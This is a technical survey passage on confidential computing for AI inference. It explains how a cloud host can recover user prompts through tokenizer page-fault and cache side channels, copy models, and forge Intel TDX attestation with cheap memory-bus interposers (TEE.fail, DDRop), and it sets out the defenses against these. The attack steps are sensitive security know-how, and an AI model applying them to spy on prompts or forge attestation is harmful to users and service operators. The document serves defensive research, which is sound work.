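TDX lets the host temporarily block a page of a virtual machine's memory for tasks such as moving the machine to another server. If the virtual machine accesses a blocked page, it stops with a page fault, and the host learns which page it tried to use. The host can then unblock the page, let the machine continue, and block the page again. Repeating this gives the host an ordered list of the pages the machine used. Researchers call this a controlled channel because the host causes the faults deliberately.

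A 4-kilobyte page holds about 59 of Llama 3.2's tokens, so the page alone does not identify the text. For finer detail, the host uses the cache, which stores data in 64-byte lines. TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read private memory, but the attempt takes longer if the virtual machine has that line in the cache. Hornetz and colleagues also found a way to detect whether the line is cached without measuring time. They check the cache at a page fault shortly after each lookup, before other activity can push the line out.

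One line can hold parts of two neighboring entries. In the example, the data the tokenizer reads for "Hello" shares a line with the entry for "fection". That entry belongs to a different bucket, so the host can rule it out.

### Results for 500 questions

The researchers ran `llama.cpp`, an open-source program for running language models, on an Intel Xeon 6736P server. The confidential virtual machine had one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and the CPU ran both the tokenizer and the model. They used the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The prompts were 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset, and the host observed each one only once.

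The similarity score for a recovered prompt is the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the original, divided by the length of the longer text and subtracted from 1. One wrong character in a 50-character question therefore gives a similarity of 98%.

A second test used 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses, Social Security numbers and card details. A detail counted as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the attack's raw output, without cleanup by a language model.

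| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

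Long details such as home addresses were harder to recover exactly, because one wrong character counted as a failure. With Llama, for example, "Ave." sometimes became "Ave/". An attacker could still read such an address, so the scores understate the leak.

The host must first find where the table's pages are in physical memory, which it does by sending its own prompts and observing the effects. For Llama 3.2, this took about ten seconds for each of 2,175 pages, or six hours in total, and the model ran about ten times slower during that time. The search located the pages with near-perfect accuracy. However, both tests in the table assumed that this preparation had already succeeded, so their results are not success rates for the whole attack.

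The six hours of preparation are a minor obstacle for an operator, who can finish before admitting any customers. The results remain valid until the model-serving program restarts. Frequent restarts would force the operator to repeat the preparation, but the researchers describe a way to reduce the roughly 4,000 preparatory prompts to about 120.

### What GPU protection changes

Hornetz and colleagues say on their project page that GPU confidentiality offers no protection against this attack, because the tokenizer usually runs on the CPU. They did not test a system with a GPU, but their reasoning is sound, because the tokenizer's lookups happen before the GPU receives anything.

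It is less certain how well the attack would work on a busy commercial service, which may use many cores and process many prompts at once, because the researchers tested neither condition. They also tested only one tokenizer program, which lays out its table the same way every time. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *OTRO* the same kind of leak in Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library, which randomizes the layout each time the server starts. They assume that a host could map the randomized table too and cite TDXRay as evidence, but the TDXRay experiments did not include a randomized layout.

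A confidential GPU helps against leaks from the model's own computation. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, August 2026) recovered prompts and responses from a TDX virtual machine without observing the tokenizer. The attack targeted PowerInfer, a program that saves time by skipping the parts of a model that are inactive for a given token, so the parts it reads depend on the text.

The host used page faults to see which of 100 chosen neurons, the model's computing units, were active for each token. It then ran its own copy of the model to list likely next tokens and tried them in order until one produced the same pattern. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the original. This monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%. When the service used a private adapter, a small set of extra weights unknown to the host, the attack still worked with the host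 monitoring 400 neurons.

This attack requires a server that runs the model on the CPU, skips inactive parts of the model and uses a base model whose weights the host has. If the model runs in a confidential GPU's own memory, the host cannot use page faults to track which weights it accesses. But for services that run only on CPUs, fixing the tokenizer is not enough to protect prompts.

### Recovering the response

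Software uses a similar lookup to convert the token numbers in the model's answer back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expected this step to leak about as much as tokenization but did not try to exploit it.

Earlier attacks had recovered text from language models outside TEEs. Hornetz and colleagues cite two from 2025, one by Adiletta and Sunar and one by Gao and colleagues. Both used a malicious program on the same computer to monitor the cache. Gao and colleagues exploited the embedding table, where the model looks up a list of numbers representing each token. The model feeds each token it generates back in to produce the next one, so these lookups can reveal the answer as well as the prompt. In September 2026, *Detokenization Leaks* described reconstructing a local model's output from cache traces of the conversion of tokens back to text.

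A confidential virtual machine blocks some of these programs' methods, such as sharing memory with the victim, but the host has the advantage of controlling when the machine runs.

### Making every lookup look the same

A partial remedy is to choose the hash function at random and keep it secret, so that the host cannot calculate the table's layout. Hornetz and colleagues warn that other attacks might not need the complete layout.

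A stronger remedy is oblivious memory access, in which a program's visible accesses do not depend on the data it looks up. Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an oblivious table, which made lookups 52 to 369 times slower. Each lookup still took only microseconds, so they considered the slowdown acceptable for short prompts. They tested this on a desktop Intel Core i9 processor, not inside TDX.

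A tokenizer may make several lookups for each token, so the time per lookup doesn't show the full delay. At five microseconds each, 100,000 lookups would take half a second. Lee and colleagues measured a complete tokenizer and found that a tuned version of this remedy made it about 19.3 times slower. Users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer, and up to 5.1 times as long. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its accesses from the host, but made tokenization 631.7 times slower.

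Their own design, OTRO, published in June 2026, avoids most of this delay. It stores the table in a random order and reads each entry from it at most once before reshuffling. It puts the entries it has read into a small separate store, which it searches in full at every lookup. If the entry it needs is there, OTRO reads a dummy entry from the main table, so the host sees the same kind of access either way.

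Reshuffling is slow, but because the tokenizer's table never changes, OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can start on the first while the CPU tokenizes the next.

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO inside a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. For prompts of the length they consider typical of production services, three of the four models produced the first word as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer. Converting the answer back to text added no measurable delay. The host can still see the prompt's length, but a service can make this information less precise by padding prompts to a few standard sizes.

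### Detecting or blocking the observation

Observing a virtual machine this way causes extra page faults and cache misses. Software inside the machine could count these events and raise an alarm if they exceeded the usual level. Hornetz and colleagues proposed this defense but did not test it.

The best time to detect the attack would be during preparation, when the model runs about ten times slower. After that, the host needs to observe a prompt only once, so an alarm may come too late to protect that prompt. A detector would also have to distinguish the attack from legitimate memory management, and the small slowdown in SparSEEty suggests that a careful host could make this difficult.

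Changes to TDX could remove the signals. Many confidential virtual machines never need the host to block their pages, but TDX has no option to turn blocking off. Hornetz and colleagues suggest adding one, or letting a virtual machine mark certain pages as permanently available. They also suggest changing the cache so that it can hold the host's and the virtual machine's versions of a line at the same time, which would remove the conflict they measured. They tested none of these changes, and changing the cache would require new processors.

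Even then, the host could use an older technique called Prime+Probe, which works on TDX, SEV-SNP and ordinary computers. The host fills part of the shared cache with its own data, lets the virtual machine run, and checks which of that data has been displaced. This is less precise, because many addresses share the same part of the cache.

### Whether software can follow Intel's and AMD's advice

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. In April 2026, Intel replied that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD responded on May 12, 2026, much as it had to SNPeek. It said that the techniques were already known and out of scope, and that developers should, where appropriate, avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

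The advice is technically correct, and OTRO shows that a fast tokenizer can follow it. But Lee and colleagues published OTRO only after both companies had responded, and they needed a new design to make the overhead tolerable. A language-model service also has much more code to protect than an encryption library, because the user's text passes through the network proxy, the tokenizer, the model and the code that assembles the answer.

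Developers also have to look for leaks in ordinary optimizations, such as the way PowerInfer skips unnecessary work. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has a similar shortcut for words that are already complete tokens. Lee and colleagues had to turn it off because the host could tell when the tokenizer used it.

A customer can use the measurement to confirm that a service runs a protected tokenizer, but only if someone has examined the measured software.

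### The same signals on AMD

TDXRay's methods are specific to Intel, but AMD hosts can also trace page faults and cache use. The SNPeek toolkit, which Zhang, Cheu and colleagues presented in February 2026, does this on SEV-SNP. They tested it on three privacy services: one that retrieves database records without revealing which ones, one that finds common items in many people's data, and one that runs customers' own queries. The study shows that an AMD host can collect the two kinds of information TDXRay needed, but not that it can recover prompts, because none of the services used a language model.

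SNPeek can slow a program much more than TDXRay did. In one test, it slowed an operation from 0.46 milliseconds to 0.56 seconds, a factor of about 1,200. A developer checking software for leaks can accept that delay, but a customer might notice it.

The researchers also showed that malicious code inside the virtual machine could send data to the host at 497 kilobits per second by deliberately creating patterns in its memory use. At that rate, sending a 2,000-character prompt would take about 0.03 seconds. An AI service that runs untrusted code in the same virtual machine as its users' prompts could leak them in a similar way.

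They found that even constant-time oblivious memory leaked information on SEV-SNP, because the host could read memory and see when the encrypted bytes changed. An oblivious tokenizer on AMD may therefore also need ciphertext hiding.

### Recovering a model's weights

For the model's owner, the risk is that the host copies the model. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, October 2024) used the ciphertext in AMD's encrypted memory to create working imitations of neural networks. AMD's encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever a program writes the same value to the same address, so the host can tell when a value has not changed.

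Neural networks often repeat values, partly because a common step called ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The pattern of repeated values reflects how the network processes its input. Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to turn such patterns into weights for a simpler model that performs the same task.

The attack produced imitations of the networks but did not recover the original weights. Two networks that classify chest X-rays were 90–95% accurate, and their imitations were 83–89% accurate. The paper reports accuracies of 77–97% overall, although one test with ten image categories and a shallow imitation model reached only 68–73%. With an imitation, an attacker could also match the original's accuracy using a number of queries equal to about 15% of its training set, instead of at least 80%.

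These were small networks and selected layers of an image model, not language models. Yuan and colleagues also simulated some of the traces, because their tracing tool did not support current AMD firmware. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that HyperTheft is limited to AMD because it depends on readable ciphertext. Ciphertext hiding should stop a host from collecting the traces through software. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results so that values rarely repeat, but they did not test this.

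Other attacks have targeted neural networks running in Intel's older SGX. In March 2025, *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* described recovering weights from partial memory-access traces. In February 2026, Park and colleagues timed each instruction to recover the number and type of layers and other design details with 93.6–97.3% accuracy.

Neither these attacks nor HyperTheft shows that a host can copy a large language model this way.

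### Google's case for adding cryptography

Google researchers helped write TDXRay and SNPeek, and the company cites them as a reason not to rely on hardware alone. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova wrote in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that they expect researchers to keep finding new side channels. They argue that an ideal system would protect data even if the TEE failed.

The system collects statistics from phones. Each phone encrypts its data and sends it in a single message, and the server adds the messages together without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, and the system adds random noise to it. Individual data stays encrypted even inside the TEE, so a host that observed the server's memory accesses would not see any one person's data processed in readable form. The TEE adds a further layer of protection and lets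 outsiders check which program is running.

This works because Google needs only the total. A language model has to process each prompt individually, which would require a more general method such as homomorphic encryption. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, August 2026) presents a tool that converts trained AI models to work on encrypted data. Google demonstrated it on a recommendation system, a fraud detector, a network-intrusion detector and a program that recognizes spoken trigger words, but not on a large language model. Kun says the computational overhead is still significant but falling rapidly.

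A language-model service can add a more limited safeguard now by sending prompts through a gateway run by another company. Zhang and colleagues point out that a host would then need the gateway's help to direct a particular person's data to a machine the host was observing. The gateway does not protect prompts that reach such a machine by chance, and many of them may contain the user's name or other identifying details.

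## Attacks on the memory bus (TEE.fail and DDRop)

A server's operator can also open the case and plug an interposer into a memory slot. The interposer can record or disturb traffic on the memory bus, the set of wires that carries data between the processor and the memory modules. Memory encryption should make the recordings useless, but the encryption in server TEEs turns the same data into the same ciphertext and doesn't detect when old data replaces new data.

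### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel and AMD servers encrypt data in memory using a secret key and the data's physical address, so the same value produces different ciphertext at different addresses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that nothing in the calculation changes between writes, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

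Suppose a program works through a secret key one bit at a time and stores each bit at the same address. In this toy example, the ciphertexts are only four characters long:

| Write | Secret bit | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7F3A | 7F3A |
| 2 | 1 | C218 | 19E4 |
| 3 | 1 | C218 | B07D |
| 4 | 0 | 7F3A | 52C6 |

Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt 7F3A, but they can see that the first and fourth bits match and that the middle two differ from those. If they know any one of the bits, they know all four. In the last column, they have nothing to compare.

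HyperTheft exploited the same repetition by reading ciphertext through software, which ciphertext hiding prevents. An interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the memory bus, so ciphertext hiding does not stop it.

### Old data that still decrypts

The second weakness is a lack of freshness. Freshness is the guarantee that a read from memory returns the most recently written value. For example, a confidential virtual machine might keep a list of who may download a model's weights. An administrator changes a contractor's entry from "allowed" to "revoked", but an interposer stops the write from reaching memory. When the processor next reads the entry, the old ciphertext is still there and decrypts correctly to "allowed".

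The check values that TDX can store with its data do not catch this, because the old check value still matches the old data.

A processor can guarantee freshness by keeping a counter for each 64-byte block of memory and raising it with every write. A terabyte contains about 17 billion such blocks, too many for their counters to fit on the chip, so the counters are kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too. The usual solution is a tree, in which further counters protect the first ones and only the top stays inside the processor. If each block of counters covers eight blocks below it, the tree takes up about a seventh as much space as the data, or more than 140 gigabytes for a terabyte. It needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. A read may require a check at every level, although caching usually reduces the number of checks.

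Intel's SGX for personal computers had this kind of protection. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025), Intel dropped it from the server version, Scalable SGX, to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. TDX and SEV-SNP also lack it.

### How the attacks became cheap

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn about a protected program by recording the memory addresses it used, since the bus carries addresses unencrypted. Estimates at the time put the cost of the recording equipment at around $170,000, which fitted AMD's view that attacks on a live memory bus took great resources.

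Two attacks on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory, undermined that view in autumn 2025. WireTap used a passive interposer, which observes memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. The researchers then used a forged attestation report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret on which the network's encryption depends.

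Battering RAM used an active interposer, which interferes with memory traffic. It grew out of BadRAM, a 2024 attack that created memory aliases. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including AMD's check for aliases at startup. The Battering RAM interposer passes such a check because it behaves normally until a switch is flipped, then redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls (researchers' description, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

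| Attack | Year | Memory | Interposer | Reported cost | Affected TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Active | Under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Active | Under $200 | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

### TEE.fail and Intel's signing keys

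Current servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record. Chuang and colleagues recorded it with old laboratory equipment by slowing the memory bus down. The attacker also controls the host's software, and so can pause the protected program at chosen moments and ensure that the target data passes through the monitored memory module.

TEE.fail targeted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each platform and which is the root of that platform's attestation. A small Intel enclave holds this key and uses it to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. Both SGX and TDX depend on this enclave.

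To sign something, the enclave picks a fresh random number *k*. It splits *k* into small pieces and uses each piece to select an entry from a table. The ciphertexts on the bus repeat, so the researchers could recognize which entry the enclave had selected each time and put *k* back together. That is enough to get the key. A signature in this scheme consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and the private key *d* follows from them, from *k* and from *h*, the hash of the signed message:

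*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r*, with the arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number

The researchers needed only one observed signature to extract the key from a fifth-generation Xeon server that Intel rated UpToDate. Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

With the platform's key, an attacker can certify their own attestation key and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as UpToDate. Extracting the key takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

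The result on AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 EPYC processor with ciphertext hiding, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's constant-time code didn't prevent this because the stored values themselves were recognizable. The keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine and were not AMD's VCEK, so this test did not yield forged AMD reports. The attack is still serious for an AI service, because a host that steals the key identifying the service to its users can impersonate the service and receive their prompts.

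An attack on one server can expose a whole fleet if the servers share a key. Secret Network shares a master key among all the machines that run its contracts, and the researchers obtained it by attacking a single node's enclave, without extracting Intel's attestation keys. A company that sends the same decryption key for its model weights to hundreds of servers runs the same risk.

### Running AI workloads unprotected

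Chuang and colleagues also tested forged Intel quotes against a service with a confidential GPU. They chose dstack, Phala's software for running applications inside TDX, and the forged quotes let them defeat TDX's protection for every application that relied on it.

The researchers then took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. The verifier accepted both this GPU report, which was genuine, and a forged TDX quote that looked genuine. With these accepted, the researchers ran two applications without any TEE protection. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to write and run code, and the other was a front end for a language model. The operator of such a front end could read every prompt and answer.

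This attack worked without any of Nvidia's secret keys because the verifier had no sound evidence that the GPU was in the same machine as the processor. GPU evidence therefore has to be bound to a particular machine.

### DDRop: writes that disappear

TEE.fail could only read data on the memory bus. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed DDRop, an attack that changes what a protected machine does (*DDRop*, 2026). The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

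DDR5 changed the format of memory commands, which made Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop causes the memory module to discard a write as faulty and keeps the processor from being notified of the error. DDRop's interposer runs at the bus's full speed, so it avoids the slowdown that could reveal a TEE.fail attack. An attacker needs control of the host's software and a few minutes of physical access to the server to install the interposer, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

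The most detailed results concern Intel TDX. Each confidential virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical ones. The TDX module manages and encrypts these tables so that the hypervisor cannot redirect a virtual machine's memory. When the hypervisor asks for a new table, the module first fills it with empty entries.

The attacker starts a virtual machine and drops the writes that should empty one of its new tables. Old ciphertext that the attacker prepared stays in the table and decrypts to entries the attacker chose. The virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this step works every time.

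If TDX protects its memory with logical integrity, the lighter mode, the attacker can also corrupt other customers' virtual machines. The researchers used this to turn on a victim's debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug bit, as in Fabricked. Once the bit was set, the hypervisor copied the victim's memory in plaintext. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, which left the victim running with its attestation status unchanged.

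The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the check values and stops an attacker from tampering with data under someone else's key, but not with their own virtual machine, whose control data is encrypted under a key the machine can use. In both modes, the researchers replaced their machine's launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. The TDX module then produced a valid report with the false measurement.

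De Meulemeester and colleagues describe logical integrity as TDX's default, but Intel's white paper describes the mode with check values as the default. A verifier should therefore look at the platform's certificate rather than assume either mode.

The researchers report that DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, so that they work with old memory contents chosen by the attacker. They describe the forged reports and the debug-mode attack as attacks on TDX.

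DDRop also works against Scalable SGX, the server version of SGX, which has the same gap in freshness protection. DDRop's reported results do not include a stolen SGX key.

### Why newer firmware does not help

Requiring a minimum firmware version works against downgrade attacks because a key stolen from old firmware carries an old version number. But the Intel key in TEE.fail came from a machine with current firmware, so its certificate lists current versions and meets any minimum that an uncompromised machine could meet.

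Intel ties each certificate to a set of version numbers, so a stolen key should lose its UpToDate rating when Intel next raises the requirements. The attacker can then install the update and extract the new key. The update doesn't change the memory encryption, so the second extraction should take no longer than the first.

A verifier can also revoke trust in a single machine, because Intel's certificates identify the platform and AMD's reports identify the chip. But someone first has to discover that an attacker stole the machine's key. A passive interposer leaves no trace in the attestation report, and a forged quote looks like any other quote from that machine.

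An owner who discovers a key theft can give the platform a new identity with a factory reset of SGX. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports and whether an owner could combine them with a physical audit and a locked enclosure. The audit matters as much as the reset because an interposer left in the server could capture the replacement key.

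Revocation is a poor defense for a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel platform, because an attacker whose key is revoked can buy another server. DDRop falsifies measurements without stealing a key, so the verifier would have to refuse the machine itself.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or anti-replay protection against someone with physical access. It points out that it published these limits in 2021, and it did not assign the DDR4 attacks a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. It recommends cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode is still worth using after DDRop because it protects other customers' virtual machines from tampering, but it does not make attestation reports trustworthy.

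AMD likewise relies on its published threat model. It did fix AMD-SB-3033, another physical attack, but it could do so in firmware. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it cannot change its memory encryption through microcode.

The researchers answer that TEEs are sold as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get that access: as an employee or contractor who can reach the racks, by tampering with the hardware before delivery, or as an authority that compels the operator to grant access. Chuang and colleagues similarly complain that many services adopt server TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, even though those TEEs rely on the operator for physical security.

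*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Intel and AMD openly exclude physical attacks in their technical documents, so whoever runs the chip is still partly responsible for securing it, because they have to keep interposers away from it.

### Guards, vetted operators and lists of known chips

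Physical security at a large cloud company is an obstacle to these attacks. The Ritual employee's essay describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An outsider with a $1,000 interposer is unlikely to reach a server there. An insider might, and the Ritual employee accepts that the whole guarantee then depends on the data center's controls.

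The customer also has to know that the machine is inside such a building. According to the essay, Google's TDX quotes carried no signature from Google when it was written, so a person could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a quote that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a way to link quotes to its own machines, and its Confidential Space service, which runs customers' packaged applications, already issued tokens signed by Google. Microsoft's Azure does provide evidence that a quote comes from its machines, but customers have to accept a proprietary layer that they cannot fully check.

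Intel has designed a general version called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the platform with a particular identifier, and the verifier checks that the quote carries the same identifier. A factory reset changes the identifier, so quotes forged under the old one no longer match a current endorsement. The tools were not yet available when the essay appeared, and nobody had announced an equivalent for SEV-SNP. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by an organization, designed to work across different kinds of TEE.

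An operator's endorsement is useful when the customer trusts that operator with the hardware. If a small AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider, users can treat the provider's signature as evidence that the AI company's staff cannot easily attach an interposer. An AI company that owns its data center would sign for its own hardware, even though it is the party users want protection from.

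Registries are meant to let someone other than the operator confirm who controls a machine. In the Proof of Cloud project, people inspect a server and record which provider controls its processor. A verifier that accepts only listed chips blocks the cheapest attack, in which someone buys a server, extracts its key at home and joins a network from there. The attacker would instead need physical access to a listed machine.

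A registry entry describes a server only as it was on the day of the inspection, and someone could move or open the server afterwards. Inspecting every processor by hand is slow, and the essay reports that the project's public log was not yet searchable. The project plans a second level based on *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which links a processor's identity to a TPM, a component that stores keys and records what software a computer has started. A third level would monitor machines continuously. Neither level was running when the essay appeared.

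The WireTap researchers advised blockchain companies to stop admitting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware before leaving for Apple, takes a more modest view of confidential computing in remarks that the essay quotes. She thinks removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal, because no security layer has ever been bulletproof. In her view, the technology is there to make forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive". The parts for DDRop cost $159, so almost all of the expense is in getting to the server and keeping the visit secret.

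### Building freshness into new processors

TechRadar says the likely hardware fixes are encryption that varies with each write, or checks for integrity and freshness, and that both are harder to scale to large memories. Varying the ciphertext would stop an observer from recognizing repeated values, which TEE.fail requires. It would not by itself expose a dropped write, because an attacker could leave the old data and its old counter in place together. Detecting a dropped write requires a record inside the processor and something like the tree of counters.

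The tree would slow the CPU's memory. In a language-model service with confidential GPUs, the GPU does most of the computation and holds the weights in its own memory, which the tree would not have to cover. The CPU's share of the work might tolerate slower memory better than a large database would, though nobody has shown this by measuring a server design. Services that run the whole model on the CPU would slow down much more, since they read the weights from main memory for every token.

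*TEE Anchor* considers waiting for such hardware unrealistic as of 2026, partly because performance contributed to the end of SGX on personal computers. Intel also plans to phase out SGX on servers in favor of TDX after its Diamond Rapids generation of Xeons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Moving to TDX will not remove the weakness, because today's TDX also encrypts memory deterministically.

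## Tying the GPU, the processor and the connection to one machine

TEE.fail showed that a verifier can accept a CPU quote and a GPU report that do not come from the same machine. Similarly, a client may receive a valid report from one machine while its network connection sends the prompt to another.

### How an Nvidia GPU attests

An Nvidia GPU with a confidential mode contains a device identity key, which Nvidia's certificates vouch for. When a Hopper GPU starts, it derives a separate attestation key from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the new public key with the identity key. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe what happens next:

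1. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements in a report and signs it with the attestation key.
3. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia and asks Nvidia's online service whether it has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, from the report. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions.
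5. The verifier compares every measurement in the report with the reference values and accepts the GPU only if they all match.

Nvidia also offers a service that runs these checks and returns a signed result. A client that uses the service has to trust that result, but the client already depends on Nvidia for the certificates and reference values.

On the newer Blackwell B200, a client likewise checks a TDX quote together with a GPU report, according to Asad and Grunseid. Each GPU has its own key, so a server that spreads a model over eight GPUs must supply eight reports.

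The GPU's attestation report does not cover the driver, which runs on the CPU. The security firm CENSUS tested H100 GPUs with TDX on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) and found that the report's measurements cover the VBIOS, the GPU's fuses and the firmware the driver loads into the GPU. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware and still tamper with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU. The CPU's attestation therefore has to cover the driver.

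The client also relies on the virtual machine's software to put the GPU into a "ready" state after each restart. The GPU accepts no work until it is in this state, but CENSUS found that the GPU's report does not include it. The software should set the GPU to "ready" only after verifying it, and should refuse a GPU in debug mode, which Asad and Grunseid had to turn on for some of their timing measurements.

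### Recognizing old GPU firmware

A match with Nvidia's reference values shows that the firmware is genuine, but it may still be old. The verifier downloads the values for whichever version the report lists, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw would still match. Unless Nvidia has withdrawn the old values, the verifier must enforce its own minimum firmware version to reject it.

The driver and the firmware it loads are easier to control than the VBIOS because they are part of the virtual machine's image. If a host replaces them with older versions, the CPU's measurements change, as long as those measurements cover the whole image. The VBIOS is stored on the graphics card, so only the GPU's report can reveal its version.

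A minimum version works only if old firmware cannot report a newer version than its own. To prevent this, AMD lists the firmware versions in the VCEK's certificate. Hopper's attestation key depends on boot measurements, so different boot code may produce a different key, but in the process above the verifier reads the version from the report. If a flaw in an old VBIOS let an attacker change the measurements before the GPU signed them, a minimum version would not stop the attack. Revoking the GPU's certificate would stop it, but the GPU would then be rejected even after an update.

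### Borrowing a GPU report

Suppose an operator wants to record prompts on a server without TEE protection. The client sends a nonce and expects to see it in both the CPU's quote and the GPU's report. The operator uses a stolen Intel key to sign a false quote containing the nonce, then sends the same nonce to a genuine H100 in another server, perhaps one rented for an hour, and that GPU returns a valid report.

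Both signatures are valid and both nonces are correct, so the client sends its prompt to the unprotected server. The nonce shows that the H100 produced its report recently, but not which computer is using that GPU.

This is much harder if the CPU quote is genuine, because the virtual machine's measured software can challenge the GPU directly and send data only over an encrypted session with it. Even if the host forwarded the traffic to a GPU in another building, only the attested GPU could decrypt it. The client therefore needs evidence of an encrypted session between the attested virtual machine and the attested GPU more than it needs evidence that both are in the same machine.

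CENSUS had to build this chain itself because Intel's service for checking both reports together did not work on Google Cloud at the time. The client first received a TDX quote containing its nonce and a fingerprint of the server's certificate, then connected to the server that held that certificate. Software on the server created a second nonce, attested the GPU and returned Nvidia's signed result. Because the client did not choose the GPU's nonce, it had to trust the measured software to make a fresh request to the right GPU.

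ENCLAVEX, a system by Schambach and colleagues, also checks the AI program itself. Many companies run their services with Kubernetes, software that manages programs across servers, and its administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. In ENCLAVEX, a key service first checks the virtual machine and its GPUs. A module in the virtual machine's kernel then measures the AI program, and the service releases the decryption keys only to the approved program. The module also disables memory dumps, which an administrator could otherwise use to copy the keys.

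ENCLAVEX's threat model includes physical attacks such as memory probing, but the system relies on TDX quotes, which an attacker can forge with a key stolen through an interposer. Most ways of linking the CPU and GPU have this limitation:

| Check | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured software challenges the GPU and encrypts data to it | The host gives a genuine virtual machine another GPU's report | A forged CPU quote for software that never made the check |
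| The CPU's report includes a fingerprint of the GPU's report | Someone swaps the GPU report on its way to the client | A forged quote that includes the borrowed report's fingerprint |
| The verifier accepts only listed pairs of CPUs and GPUs | An attacker uses a key or GPU from an unlisted machine | Key theft from a listed machine |

A list of pairs needs someone to record which GPU belongs with which processor and to update the list after every repair.

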